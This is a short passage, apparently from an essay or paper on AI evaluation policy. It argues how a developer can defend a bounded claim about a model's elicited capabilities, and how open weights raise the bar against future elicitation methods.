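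It is therefore reasonable to ask for a test with a different weakness, and a developer can eventually meet that demand. A developer who has varied the prompts, the training, the kinds of fact and the way the model learned them can defend a claim limited to a stated deployment and period. Critics who reject the claim should be able to name a source of error that none of the tests covered. If the developer can still withdraw the model, the possibility that someone may find a better elicitation method is a reason to set an early date for the next test. If the weights are public, people will keep using the model after someone finds that method, so the developer would have to defend the claim against all future elicitation from the start.
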